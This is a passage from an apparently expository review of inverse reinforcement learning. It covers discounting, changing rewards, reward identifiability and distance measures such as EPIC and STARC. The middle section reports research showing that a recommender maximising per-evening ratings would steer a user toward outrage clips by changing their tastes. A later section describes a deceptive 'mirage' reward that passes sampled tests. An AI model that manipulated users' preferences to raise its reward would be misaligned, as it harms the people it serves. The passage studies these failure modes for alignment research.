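The term z₁ is the log odds of repair at date 1 minus those at date 2, and z₂ is the same difference between dates 2 and 3. For each date, h is −log(1 − p) for a worn machine minus the same quantity for a good one, where p is the probability of repair. The term d is the effect of a repair on the chance of wear at the next date, and ρ measures how far wear persists without a repair. In Liu and Lin's example, the formula gives −0.1057/−0.1321 = 0.80, the value they used to generate the choices.

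With only two dates, every γ between 0 and 1 fits. Even with enough dates, the data may constrain γ very little. In a simulation where choices carried little information about discounting, the 95 per cent confidence set typically covered the whole search range after 10,000 recorded histories, and still had a median width of 0.74 after a million. When the simulated agents had a bias towards the present, including it in the model reduced the systematic error in the estimate of their long-run discount factor, but raised the typical error from 0.083 to 0.109, again with a million histories. A million real histories would also come from people who differ in both patience and taste.

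### Assuming a shorter horizon

Some engineers deliberately use a shorter planning horizon than the demonstrator's. A receding-horizon method looks a fixed number of steps, H, beyond the current state, and this window moves with the agent. A 2015 version by MacGlashan and Littman ignores rewards beyond the window. With a window of 30 days, such a learner could explain most of the 99 dull days only by inferring that the person liked them.

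Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, use a model that accounts for the driver's destination even when it is far away. For the first H road segments, the model assumes that the driver chooses among all routes at random, favouring better ones. After that, it assumes that the driver takes the best route to the destination, which a computer can find with little computation. The model becomes a version of maximum entropy IRL when H is unlimited, and it assumes that the driver always takes the best route when H = 0.

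They found that H = 10 predicted routes most accurately and trained 70 per cent faster than maximum entropy IRL. They suspect that real drivers also compare nearby options carefully and approximate the rest. But the shorter horizon improved accuracy only slightly. In nine test areas, the best version matched 50.3 per cent of car trips exactly, against 50.1 per cent for maximum entropy IRL with the same kind of reward function. Most of the system's improvement over the older hand-tuned routes did not come from the shorter horizon. H measures how carefully drivers compare routes, not how far ahead they care. The model doesn't discount at all, and it is given every destination.

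Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask when a horizon that is too short gives better results than the true one. Let γ₀ be the expert's discount factor and γ̂ the one the learner uses, no larger than γ₀. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy falls short of the expert's by at most

(2R_max/(1 − γ̂)²) · √(log(|S||Π|/2δ)/(2N)) + R_max · (1/(1 − γ₀) − 1/(1 − γ̂))

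where R_max is the largest reward, N the number of recorded state-action pairs, |S| the number of states, and |Π| the number of policies that are best for some candidate reward. The part with the square root is the error from limited data. It grows with γ̂, because a learner that looks further ahead can make more policies look optimal and so has more ways to overfit. The rest is the cost of planning with the wrong discount factor, which falls to zero as γ̂ approaches γ₀. Somewhere in between, the total can be lowest.

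The bound is very loose. With γ₀ = 0.99, γ̂ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, it allows a loss of 90 from the wrong discount factor alone, when the expert can collect at most 100. The overfitting argument also relies on a strong assumption. Xu and colleagues take |Π| to be 1 at γ̂ = 0, which is true only if all the candidate rewards agree on the best immediate action in each state. If they may disagree, every policy is already optimal for some reward at γ̂ = 0.

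Their experiments are more persuasive. They tried 20 values of γ̂ on four kinds of grid task, all with γ₀ = 0.99, using both Ng and Russell's algorithm and maximum entropy IRL. For each value, they learned a reward from 80 per cent of the recorded choices, and they kept the value whose reward best predicted the remaining 20 per cent. The best value was below 0.99 in every task and with every amount of data. Choosing γ̂ this way worked almost as well as choosing it with full knowledge of the expert's actions, and clearly better than using the true value.

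But Xu and colleagues measure success by the number of states in which the learned policy takes the expert's action. Their procedure picks a discount factor that predicts well, and in these tests it made the expert look less patient than they were. A γ̂ that is too low is fine for imitation, but in value learning it inflates the inferred delayed rewards. In the ten-step example, the delayed reward was inferred to be 1.71 instead of 0.66.

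### Goals that take years

None of these methods has been applied to a goal that takes years. Alice had nine days, the agents on the grids walked a short distance, and Liu and Lin simulated seven dates. The assumed discount factor matters far more for longer goals, because the learner raises it to a much higher power. If each step is a day, a reward ten years away keeps about 69 per cent of its value with γ = 0.9999 and under 3 per cent with γ = 0.999, so the same behaviour leads to estimates of that reward that differ by a factor of about 27. An engineer could put the reward only ten steps away by using steps of a year, but would then have to describe everything a person did in a year as a single action.

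Asking people about their goals is easier than inferring them from behavior. A medical student can name in one sentence a goal that a year of records of her reading would leave in doubt. Her answer is good evidence of what she is aiming for today, but it may not predict what she does later. The naive gym member would also have sincerely promised to exercise, and the student may want something else by the time she qualifies.

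## A reward that does not change

Most IRL algorithms also assume a stationary reward, which means that the function R assigns each state the same reward throughout the demonstrations and after the learned system goes into use. A medical student who no longer wants to be a doctor by the time she qualifies violates this assumption.

Behaviour can vary even when the reward stays fixed. A commuter who cycles on dry days and takes the bus on wet ones may have a single reward function, as long as the state includes the weather. A beginner who gets better at reaching a fixed goal also fits the assumption.

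Because R never changes, every observation adds evidence about the same unknown. Suppose that on dry days the commuter gets one more unit of reward from cycling than from taking the bus, so that with β = 1 she cycles 73 per cent of the time. A learner that estimates this difference from the odds that she cycles will typically be off by about 0.23 after 100 dry days and 0.11 after 400. But if her preference reverses halfway through the 400 days, she will cycle on about half of them. The learner will then infer that she is indifferent, though she never was, and calculate a typical error of only 0.1.

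If an engineer added the date to the state, even a reward function that changed daily would count as stationary, but each day's behaviour would be evidence only about that day's reward. To infer a changing reward, a program needs some assumption about how the reward changes.

### Changes an algorithm can follow

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward changes rarely, and look for the explanation with the fewest switches. Write πₜ(a|s) for the probability that the agent takes action a in state s at step t. Under the maximum entropy model, every reward function that explains this policy has the form

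rₜ(s,a) = log πₜ(a|s) + νₜ(s) − γE[νₜ₊₁(s′)]

where νₜ(s) is the value of being in state s at step t. The learner doesn't know these values, and if the reward can change at every step, any values will do, as long as they are zero after the last step.

Requiring the reward to stay the same for several steps narrows the choice. On a grid of 25 squares with five actions, explaining one step means solving 125 equations, one for each pair of a state and an action. There are 150 unknowns, namely 125 rewards and 25 values, so a solution always exists. Two steps with the same reward give 250 equations but only 175 unknowns, and a constant reward will usually fail to fit unless the agent's reward really was constant. The algorithm uses this as its test:

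1. Start at the last step and find the longest stretch ending there that a single reward function can explain.
2. Record a switch where that stretch begins.
3. Repeat from there, working backwards, until the stretches reach the first step.

Shehab and colleagues prove that no other explanation has fewer switches. Each stretch extends as far back as possible, so the last switch in any other explanation can't come earlier, nor can the one before it, and covering every step back to the first takes at least as many stretches.

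They tested the algorithm on 50-step tasks in which the reward switched five times, at random steps. The algorithm found all five switches when it was given the agent's exact policy. The table shows its results when it had to estimate the policy from recorded runs, averaged over ten sets of rewards.

| Recorded runs | Switches found (5 is correct) | Agreement with the true intervals (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) |
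|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |
| 1 million | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| 4 million | 4.8 | 0.97 |
| 8 million | 5.0 | 1.00 |

With less data the program reported fewer switches, because it chooses the simplest explanation within the margin of error. It also needs many runs in which the reward switches at the same steps, because it estimates what the agent does at step 17, for example, by comparing many runs at that step. This is an obstacle to using the program on people, since a person lives through the year in which they change their mind only once.

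In a second method, Shehab and colleagues let the reward change at every step but assume that it always combines the same few features in different proportions. When they added barriers to the grid, the rewards this method had learned predicted the best behaviour almost as well as the true rewards did. A method with a fixed reward did worse, even though it received the correct features.

Nguyen and colleagues assume that switches between reward functions have observable causes. In their example, a driver heading for lunch by the highway changes route when an electronic toll takes effect. Their model gives the driver several reward functions and a probability of switching that depends on current features, such as the toll. With two reward functions, the probability of moving from the first to the second is exp(x)/(1 + exp(x)), where x is a weighted sum of those features. If the toll raises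 x from −3 to 1, the probability rises from 5 to 73 per cent. Their algorithm works like the 2011 clustering algorithm, but it sorts single steps instead of whole recordings, and the engineer must again specify the number of reward functions. The model also assumes that the probability of a switch depends only on the current features and the current reward function.

This rules out fatigue and thirst, which build up over time. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, estimate the current goal with a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of what has happened so far. Storing past positions explicitly multiplies the number of states. In a maze with 127 locations, a method that stores pairs of successive positions needs 16,129. Sheng and colleagues used recordings of ten thirsty mice that explored such a maze in the dark for seven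 hours. They settled on three goals, which they identify as seeking water, going home and exploring. The fit kept improving as they allowed more goals, but they chose three partly because the improvement levelled off after that and partly because the maze offered only two obvious things to seek. Behavioural data are unlikely to settle how many goals a person has if they don't settle it for a mouse in a maze.

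A reward can seem to change when it is fixed but depends on history. For example, an agent delivering coffee gets a reward for entering the office only if it has the coffee. Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, represent this with a reward machine, a short list of memory states (such as "no coffee yet" and "has coffee") with rules for moving between them. Including the memory state in the agent's state makes the reward stationary. Their program infers the machine from behaviour alone, except that the engineer has to supply the number of memory states and the list of possible reward values. In a version with weak and strong coffee, the program then earned an average of 2.0 per run, against 1.37 for the error-prone demonstrator.

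The problem is much easier if the engineer knows when the reward changed. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) split the record at those moments and run a version of Ng and Russell's algorithm on each segment, requiring good choices only in the states the agent visited. In one test, a simulated snake chased a reward that appeared in 48 places over 2,022 actions. The program found the right square every time, in under half a second of computing, but Zhu and colleagues had given it the time of each change.

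A learner can also forget gradually. In the simplest method, it moves its estimate a fixed fraction μ of the way towards each new observation. With μ = 0.1, an observation keeps 12 per cent of its original weight after 20 more have arrived. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, analyses a more elaborate algorithm with a constant step size μ, for a reward that jumps at random among a fixed set of versions. If the jumps are rare compared with the speed of learning, the algorithm can treat the reward as nearly constant. If they happen at a similar rate, the estimate follows them. If they come faster, the algorithm recovers only an average of the versions, weighted by the share of time each one holds, which is the mistake the learner made about the commuter. With a larger μ, the estimate follows changes sooner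 but is noisier.

Most of these methods explain behaviour using reward functions inferred from past behaviour. This works for a mouse that will be thirsty again, or a driver who will face the same toll next week. But people also come to value things they have never valued before. Records of how a couple spend their weekends before they have children don't reveal the reward function they will have as parents, and a switching model fitted to those records would still explain their behaviour as parents with one of the old reward functions.

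### Changes the system causes

A system that acts on what it has learned can also change what its user wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process to cover this. Their dynamic-reward version has states s, actions a, a set of cognitive states θ, a separate reward function R_θ for each θ, and transition probabilities

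T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

which give the chance that action a moves the world to s′ and the person to θ′. The cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person judges outcomes, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. An engineer could fold θ into the ordinary state, but would still have to decide which θ should judge the result.

Suppose a video service suggests either a nature documentary or an outrage clip each evening. The user currently values a documentary at 5 and a clip at 1. Watching one clip permanently changes those values to 2 for a documentary and 8 for a clip. The table gives the totals over 30 evenings.

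| Who judges | Documentaries every evening | Clips every evening |
|---|---|---|
| The user's tastes on each evening | 150 | 233 |
| The original tastes throughout | 150 | 30 |
| The changed tastes throughout | 60 | 240 |

A service that maximises the ratings the user gives each evening will choose the clips, even though they score far lower by the user's original tastes. Over three evenings, the clips already get higher ratings in total, 17 against 15.

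This can happen without anyone intending it. Engineers who assume that tastes don't change treat every click as a measurement of the same reward, and a system that learns by trial and error will learn that users who get clips click more in total. An IRL program later run on the log under the same assumption would probably treat the user's reluctance on the first evening as noise, given the enthusiasm on the other 29, and infer that the user had liked clips all along.

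Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for two cognitive states, with deterministic transitions and an irreversible change. If the average reward per step is higher after the change than the best available without it (here 8 against 5), then over a long enough horizon every policy that maximises reward as the person experiences it will cause the change. A shorter horizon removes this incentive but can create others. Clickbait gets a click today but reduces trust in the service later, so a system that optimises only for the next step favours it. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

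Some evidence suggests that online platforms affect their users in related ways. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing which posts people saw shifted the emotions they expressed. In another study, people who left Facebook before the 2018 US election became less politically polarised, followed the news less and reported greater well-being. These results show effects on mood and opinion, but it is harder to say whether anyone's values changed.

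### Eight definitions of alignment

If a person's tastes can change, a designer has to say which tastes the system should serve. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers and find a fault in each.

| Definition | What the system maximises | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each moment, judged by the tastes of that moment | Often rewards influence, as with the clips |
| Final reward | Everything, judged by the tastes at the end | Invites influence even over a single step |
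| Initial reward | Everything, judged by the tastes at the start | Can lock those tastes in, or drive the person away from them |
| Natural shifts reward | Each moment, judged by the tastes the person would have had without the system | Gives up on better changes, and can still invite influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave the course of the person's tastes unaltered | Often allows little except inaction |
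| Myopic reward | The present step only | Still allows clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | Everything, judged by one set of tastes that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose those tastes, and the system can still drive the person away from them |
| ParetoUD | Policies that every possible set of tastes rates at least as highly as inaction | Often allows only inaction |

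Initial reward is the closest to ordinary IRL, but it can still give the system a reason to change people. Carroll and colleagues adapt a counterexample from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. A system serving that ambition encourages him to write. Once he is a poet he hates the life, but the system keeps him at it because the life still scores well by his original tastes.

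In the video example, real-time and final reward choose the clips, while initial and myopic reward choose the documentaries. Natural shifts, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD also choose the documentaries if the user would have watched them without the service. The cautious definitions seem to get this case right. But the numbers could be the same if the documentaries were a familiar detective series and the clips were operas, tedious on the first evening and a lasting pleasure afterwards. The cautious definitions would then keep the user away from opera for life. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with other examples, and conclude that the formal structure of a problem may not determine which influence is acceptable.

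Their examples are deliberately tiny, and they assume that the designer knows every reward function and how each action changes the person. They argue that this strengthens the conclusion, since the difficulty remains even with full knowledge. The argument is persuasive for these eight definitions, but they acknowledge that their model cannot directly express what people want their future tastes to be. A user might say in advance that they would like to learn to love opera and would hate to get hooked on outrage, which would distinguish the two stories.

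### Changed values or new information

Some apparent changes of value may be changes of belief. The commuter who gave up cycling may have read how many cyclists get hurt on her road. If she has always cared this much about safety, her reward for arriving unhurt has not changed, only her estimate of the risk. Her beliefs can then be modeled separately, as with the walker and the closed café. Kanwal and Tran report that in their earlier research, students' preferences about education changed when someone corrected their mistaken theories about it. Since the cognitive states in Carroll and colleagues' model include beliefs, some of the conflicts between a person's earlier and later tastes might disappear if the person had the same facts at both times.

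This reply doesn't cover every case. Kanwal and Tran collect evidence that preferences also change when people learn no new facts. Adolescents care more about novelty and the approval of their peers, and older people more about close relationships. Hunger changes how people weigh risks. After a choice, people often come to like the chosen option more, especially if their preference was weak to begin with. Perhaps all these people want happiness and have only revised their views about where to find it, as a defender could argue, but a value that general gives a learner almost no guidance. The learner would have to infer what each person believed about happiness at each age, and those beliefs would change as much as the preferences did.

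People who accept the reply often propose informed preferences as the target, meaning what someone would want if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. In Carroll and colleagues' scheme this is a privileged reward. It works well for the commuter, and it would also rule out outrage clips that work by spreading false rumours. Opera is harder because a newcomer can't learn from a description what it is like to love it, and by the time she has heard enough to know, her tastes have changed. The designer still has to decide whether her new preferences are better informed or just different.

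### Standards and limits

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems with broad roles, because it is unclear what alignment with a person means when that person's preferences change or conflict from one situation to another. They would keep learned reward functions for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other. They think a general assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in those standards should help negotiate them.

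A good librarian may lend someone a difficult novel that changes their taste in books, but would not try to get them hooked on anything. A standard like this can allow the opera and forbid the clips without deciding which tastes are the user's true ones, because it concerns how the service treats people. But IRL can no longer learn the target from the user's behaviour. It might learn from recordings how librarians behave, but someone would have to pick out the good librarians. Standards change too. In the early 1960s most American doctors preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer, and by the late 1970s most preferred to tell them. A system trained on the earlier standard would have kept applying it after doctors had changed their minds.

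Kanwal and Tran keep preferences in the picture but limit how a system may change them. The system improves its best estimate of the person's well-being, subject to five constraints:

- It should not set the person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values against one another.
- The person should endorse the outcome when looking back on it.
- Their preferences should not move too far or too fast because of the system.
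- The factual beliefs behind those preferences should not become less accurate.
- The less certain the system is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

The limit on influence has an explicit formula:

Σₜ d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ]) ≤ B

Here E_π[θₜ] stands for the person's expected preferences at time t if the system follows policy π, and E_π₀[θₜ] for their expected preferences under a baseline policy π₀. The function d measures the distance between the two, and B is the total influence allowed. A second limit caps the distance at each step.

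In the video example, suppose the original tastes score 0, the changed tastes score 1, and the baseline is documentaries every evening. Showing clips from the start puts the user at a distance of 1 on 29 evenings, for a total of 29. A budget of B = 5 would make the service wait until the 25th evening to show clips, and a cap of 0.5 on each step would forbid them altogether. The same limits would forbid the opera. For education, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the system with a human tutor. If the baseline were a friend who takes people to the opera, the distance would be zero and the service could recommend the opera freely. The choice of baseline therefore largely determines which changes in taste are allowed, which is what the formula was meant to determine.

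Requiring people to endorse the outcome afterwards has the same weakness as using final reward, since a user hooked on clips may be glad of them. Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. Their own constraints are more flexible, but Kanwal and Tran do not specify how to measure preferences and distances or how large each budget should be. They have run no experiments, and they concede that leaving people alone is a poor baseline when their preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination.

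Kanwal and Tran say that a simple model may be enough where a system's influence on a person is slight and passing. A navigation app can refit its estimate of a driver's tastes every month, and an out-of-date estimate will usually cause nothing worse than a slow journey. But when a companion program has talked to someone every day for ten years, much of the evidence about what that person wants will reflect wants the program has helped to form.

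## Success judged by how the learned policy performs

Roboticists usually did not need to know whether they had found the true reward. If a car drives well on the roads where people will use it, a wrong reward does no harm there. Abbeel and Ng had no true reward to compare with, so they judged each policy by how it drove. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls this the rollout method, in which researchers train a policy on the learned reward and then examine what it does. They may reject a good reward because training failed for other reasons. They may also accept a bad one, which is the more serious error in value learning.

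### Two rewards that pass the same test

Suppose a learner observes a driver only on roads where a camera enforces every speed limit. The learner uses two features. The first equals 1 for each kilometre driven within the limit, and the second equals 1 for each kilometre without a fine. The learner also knows that speeding saves time worth 0.3 per kilometre. The table gives the reward per kilometre for a driver who cares only about the limit, with weights (1, 0), and for one who cares only about fines, with weights (0, 1).

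| | Weights (1, 0) | Weights (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, keeps to the limit | 1 | 1 |
| Camera, speeds | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| No camera, keeps to the limit | 1 | 1 |
| No camera, speeds | 0.3 | 1.3 |

The two reward functions are identical on roads with cameras, so every choice the driver makes there has the same probability under both. A Bayesian learner would therefore keep its initial odds however much of this driving it observed. Ng and Russell's rule of thumb can't separate them either, because the gap between the best action and the next best is 0.7 for both. A car trained on either reward will pass any test on these roads. On a road without cameras, the car with weights (1, 0) keeps to the limit and the car with weights (0, 1) speeds.

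The difference can also appear when the roads stay the same and only the car's control over its movements changes. Gleave and colleagues describe two reward functions on a small grid that lead to the same best path when every move succeeds. If the agent sometimes slips, the best paths differ, because under one of the rewards it is worth accepting a small penalty to stay away from a cliff.

### What behaviour leaves open

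Some differences between reward functions never affect behaviour, such as a change of scale or a constant added to every reward. Another is potential shaping, the change of reward behind the earlier result on wrong discount factors. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described it in 1999. With any number Φ(s) for each state s, the new reward is

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose a commuter goes from home over a bridge to the office, with γ = 0.9, Φ = 5 for the bridge and Φ = 0 elsewhere. Reaching the bridge adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the reward. Leaving it one step later subtracts 5, which is discounted to 4.5, so the trip is worth the same as before. Staying on the bridge forever doesn't help, because each further step subtracts 0.5, and the discounted total of those losses is also 4.5. Whatever the transition probabilities, the additions cancel along every path except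 for −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Gleave and colleagues note that any other addition to the reward will change the best policies for some reward function in some environment.

Behaviour in a single environment leaves the reward function even less certain. Suppose someone takes a bus that is on time on half of days. A reward of 1 whether or not the bus is on time gives the same average as a reward of 11 for a punctual bus and −9 for a late one, so both explain the person's choice equally well. If a new timetable makes the bus punctual on 60 per cent of days, the first reward function still gives an average of 1, but the second gives 0.6 × 11 − 0.4 × 9 = 3. A system using the second might recommend the bus to someone who would now rather cycle.

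The formula that Shehab and colleagues used for changing rewards also covers fixed rewards when behaviour is Boltzmann with the randomness bonus. Cao and colleagues prove that any choice of state values gives a reward function that fits the policy. On the grid of 25 squares with five actions, that leaves 25 numbers undetermined, one for each square. Behaviour shows how attractive an action is overall, but not how much of that comes from the immediate reward and how much from the states that follow.

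### Observing the same person elsewhere

A second environment can separate the two. If the person has the same reward function in both environments, the formula must give the same R(s,a) in both. On the 25-square grid, this gives 125 equations in 50 unknown values. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward is determined up to an added constant if the person's actions have sufficiently different effects in the two environments. They also prove that in some cases a different discount factor is enough. When the environments are nearly alike, though, small errors in the estimated policies can produce large errors in the reward.

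Changing someone's surroundings is easier than changing their patience. For the driver, one road without cameras would be enough if choices were perfect, since the two rewards recommend opposite actions there. A careful experimenter can go further and design the surroundings. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an experimenter who can set the transition probabilities at will needs very few experiments to identify the reward of an optimal agent:

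1. Pair up the states and let the agent choose, in each pair, between staying where it is and moving to the other state. The better state of each pair goes through to the next round, until only the best state of all remains.
2. Find the worst state in the same way.
3. For every other state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. Adjust the odds, halving the range of possible rewards each time.

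With 1,024 states, it takes ten experiments to find the best state, ten to find the worst, and ten more to determine the rewards of all the other states to within about a thousandth of the full range. So few are needed because a single experiment can test all the states at once. The experiments don't determine the zero point or the unit of reward, but these don't affect the agent's behaviour.

Real experimenters have less control. Amin and Singh also consider one who can only build walls in a maze. An agent that always walks to square x might also value square y, which is on the way. If walls make the route to x long enough, the agent settles for y, and the length of the detour it refuses shows how much less it values y. In tests on a grid of 100 squares, where the highest reward was 10, the best method limited to one maze still misjudged at least one square's reward by more than 5. Using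 a series of mazes, each chosen to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, was an effective way to identify the reward.

Researchers can't block off parts of a person's life to see how they respond, but people face some variety of tasks anyway. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) uses tasks that arise this way. Each task has its own known goal, such as parking a car, and the person brings the same unknown concerns to all of them, such as courtesy to other drivers. The machine proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal is clearly worse than what they would have done.

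The machine keeps a region of weights that fit every correction so far and acts on the weights at the centre of that region. Each correction shrinks the region, by at least 3 per cent if there are 15 features. Amin and colleagues prove that the total number of mistakes is at most proportional to d² log(d/ε), where d is the number of features and ε is the shortfall the person tolerates. This bound holds even if the tasks come in the least helpful order.

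This guarantee is attractive because it covers new tasks and doesn't require the machine ever to identify the reward. But it limits only how many mistakes the machine makes, not how bad each one is. It also depends on the person noticing each mistake. Amin and colleagues say that a mistake nobody notices arguably shouldn't count as one, which is reasonable for parking but less so for a medical decision whose effects take years to appear. All of these results assume that the demonstrator either chooses well in every environment or makes errors that follow a known formula.

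### When the assumed model is slightly wrong

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out what the three most common models of a demonstrator leave undetermined about the reward function, and which errors in those models are harmless. They assume unlimited data and a system that acts in the environment where it learned.

| Assumed demonstrator | What the learner recovers | Errors that leave this intact |
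|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | The best policies, but usually not the ranking of the rest | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | The ranking of all policies | A wrong β |
| Maximum entropy | The ranking of all policies | A wrong weight on randomness |

A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality and needs only the best policies can tolerate a much wider range of behaviour. The person's mistakes may follow any pattern, as long as every action has some chance of occurring and the best action in each state is also the most frequent. A skilled driver should meet this condition easily, but someone who leaves letters from the hospital unopened week after week may well fail it.

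None of the three models is robust to errors in the transition probabilities or the discount factor. If the rewards in the bus example become 1 + x and 1 − x instead of 11 and −9, the average is 1 for any x when the bus is punctual half the time, but 1 + 0.02x when the true figure is 51 per cent. The behaviour doesn't limit x, so a tiny error in the transition probabilities can do as much damage as the error in the discount factor discussed earlier.

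The same argument applies when the learner's model is correct but the environment later changes. Skalse and Abate prove that if the transition probabilities differ in even one state, some pairs of reward functions that explained the old behaviour are as opposed as two reward functions can be in the new environment. Ambiguity about the reward that was harmless before the change can therefore become a serious problem after it.

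These are worst cases, and they affect a learner only if it picks an unlucky x. A short feature list allows fewer such choices, although two features were enough in the driver and camera examples. Skalse and Abate report that most of their analysis carries over when the candidate rewards are restricted or some are more likely than others. They also prove that an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can lead to a large error in the reward, but this result is much less worrying because the proof relies on people with almost no preferences. They conclude that engineers should use IRL cautiously for learning preferences, evaluate the learned rewards carefully and combine them with other evidence.

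### Comparing rewards directly

Evaluating a learned reward requires a measure of its error. The sum of squared differences between two reward functions is unsuitable, because R and 100R are far apart by that measure but lead to the same behaviour. R and −R lead to opposite behaviour, yet they are close together if all the rewards are tiny. Skalse and Abate make this objection to the theorem of Hong and colleagues, which uses the squared error in the reward parameters.

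Gleave and colleagues proposed a measure called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first converts each reward function to a standard form that removes any potential shaping:

C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)]

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random from distributions the engineer chooses. Raising Φ(s) lowers the reward for leaving s, but it lowers the average reward for leaving s by the same amount, and the formula subtracts that average. The other two terms cancel Φ(s′) and any constant. EPIC then samples many transitions and computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards. The distance is

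D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

which is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites. Correlation ignores scale, so R and 100R are at distance 0.

In the example of the two drivers, each kilometre can be treated as a separate decision, so γ = 0 and the standard form is the reward minus its average over the two actions on that kind of road. If the sample contains both kinds of road and both actions equally often, ρ is about 0.37 and the distance is 0.56. If every sampled road has a camera, the distance is 0. EPIC can compare rewards on roads where nobody has driven, but only if the engineer thinks to include those roads in the sample.

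Gleave and colleagues tested whether the distance predicts performance. A simulated object had to move around a wall to reach a goal, and several methods learned reward functions from artificial data. The researchers then trained new policies on each learned reward, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. In the table, scores closer to zero are better, and the distances come from a mixture of random and expert movement.

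| Reward function | Distance from the true reward | Policy learned together with the reward, original maze | New policy, original maze | New policy, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | – | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.03 | – | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.06 | – | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| IRL, reward depends on the state | 0.40 | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
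| IRL, reward depends on state and action | 0.89 | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage", designed to deceive | 0.40 | – | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The IRL method trains a policy alongside the reward, and those policies did about as well as one trained on the true reward, so the method would have seemed successful if judged by them. But new policies trained on the same rewards failed badly, even in the original maze. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable for the movements the original policies made but not for the different movements a new policy tries while it learns. The distance had revealed the problem before the new policies were trained.

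The measure's main weakness is that it can't show what a reward does in situations missing from the sample. The deceptive reward equals the true reward except near one spot that the object rarely visits, where it is higher than at the goal. When the sample came from random movement alone, the deceptive reward's distance from the true reward was only 0.017, lower than that of any learned reward. The rollout method has the same weakness, as does any test that leaves out some situations.

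*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduces a family of distance measures that also remove the ambiguity in the bus example. Two rewards are at distance 0 exactly when they rank all policies in the same order. Up to constant factors, the distance gives both an upper and a lower limit on the most reward a system can lose by following one reward instead of the other. EPIC gives only an upper limit, and by a weaker standard.

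Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments with 32 states. The distance between two rewards had a correlation with the actual loss of 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for the comparable version of STARC. In a simulated robot arm task, STARC ranked four altered rewards in the expected order. But it estimated the distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it at about 0.90, when the correct distance was 0, probably because sampling noise adds up. A small true distance is a strong guarantee, but an estimate from samples may be good only for ranking candidates. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) extends this work to cases where few transitions are available.

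All these tests compare the learned reward with a true one. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that a true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing learned rewards with one another instead, reasoning that a result several methods agree on is more likely to be right. This would catch errors peculiar to one method. But if every method assumes Boltzmann rationality, they may all make the same mistake and conclude that the patient prefers not to know what the hospital has written. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) proposes using psychologists' models of how people infer each other's goals as another benchmark, but this test would be only as good as those models.

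### Rewards recovered from language models

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) reviews the field of language model alignment as a form of IRL. Other researchers run IRL on the finished model to find out what its training rewarded. Language models offer an unusual test of IRL because researchers can know exactly which reward shaped a model's behaviour.

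Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, trained two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language, using a reward they had built themselves. They then treated the trained models' outputs as demonstrations and looked for a reward that scored them above the toxic outputs of the untrained models. They judged the result in three ways:

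- whether it classified texts correctly as toxic or harmless
- whether it ranked texts in the same order as the original reward
- whether a new model trained on it became less toxic

In a preliminary test, the recovered reward classified most of 500 short sentences correctly, and its rank correlation with the true reward was 0.40. In the main experiments, the rewards recovered from both models classified more than 84 per cent of texts correctly. New models trained on these recovered rewards did as well as or better than those trained on the original reward.

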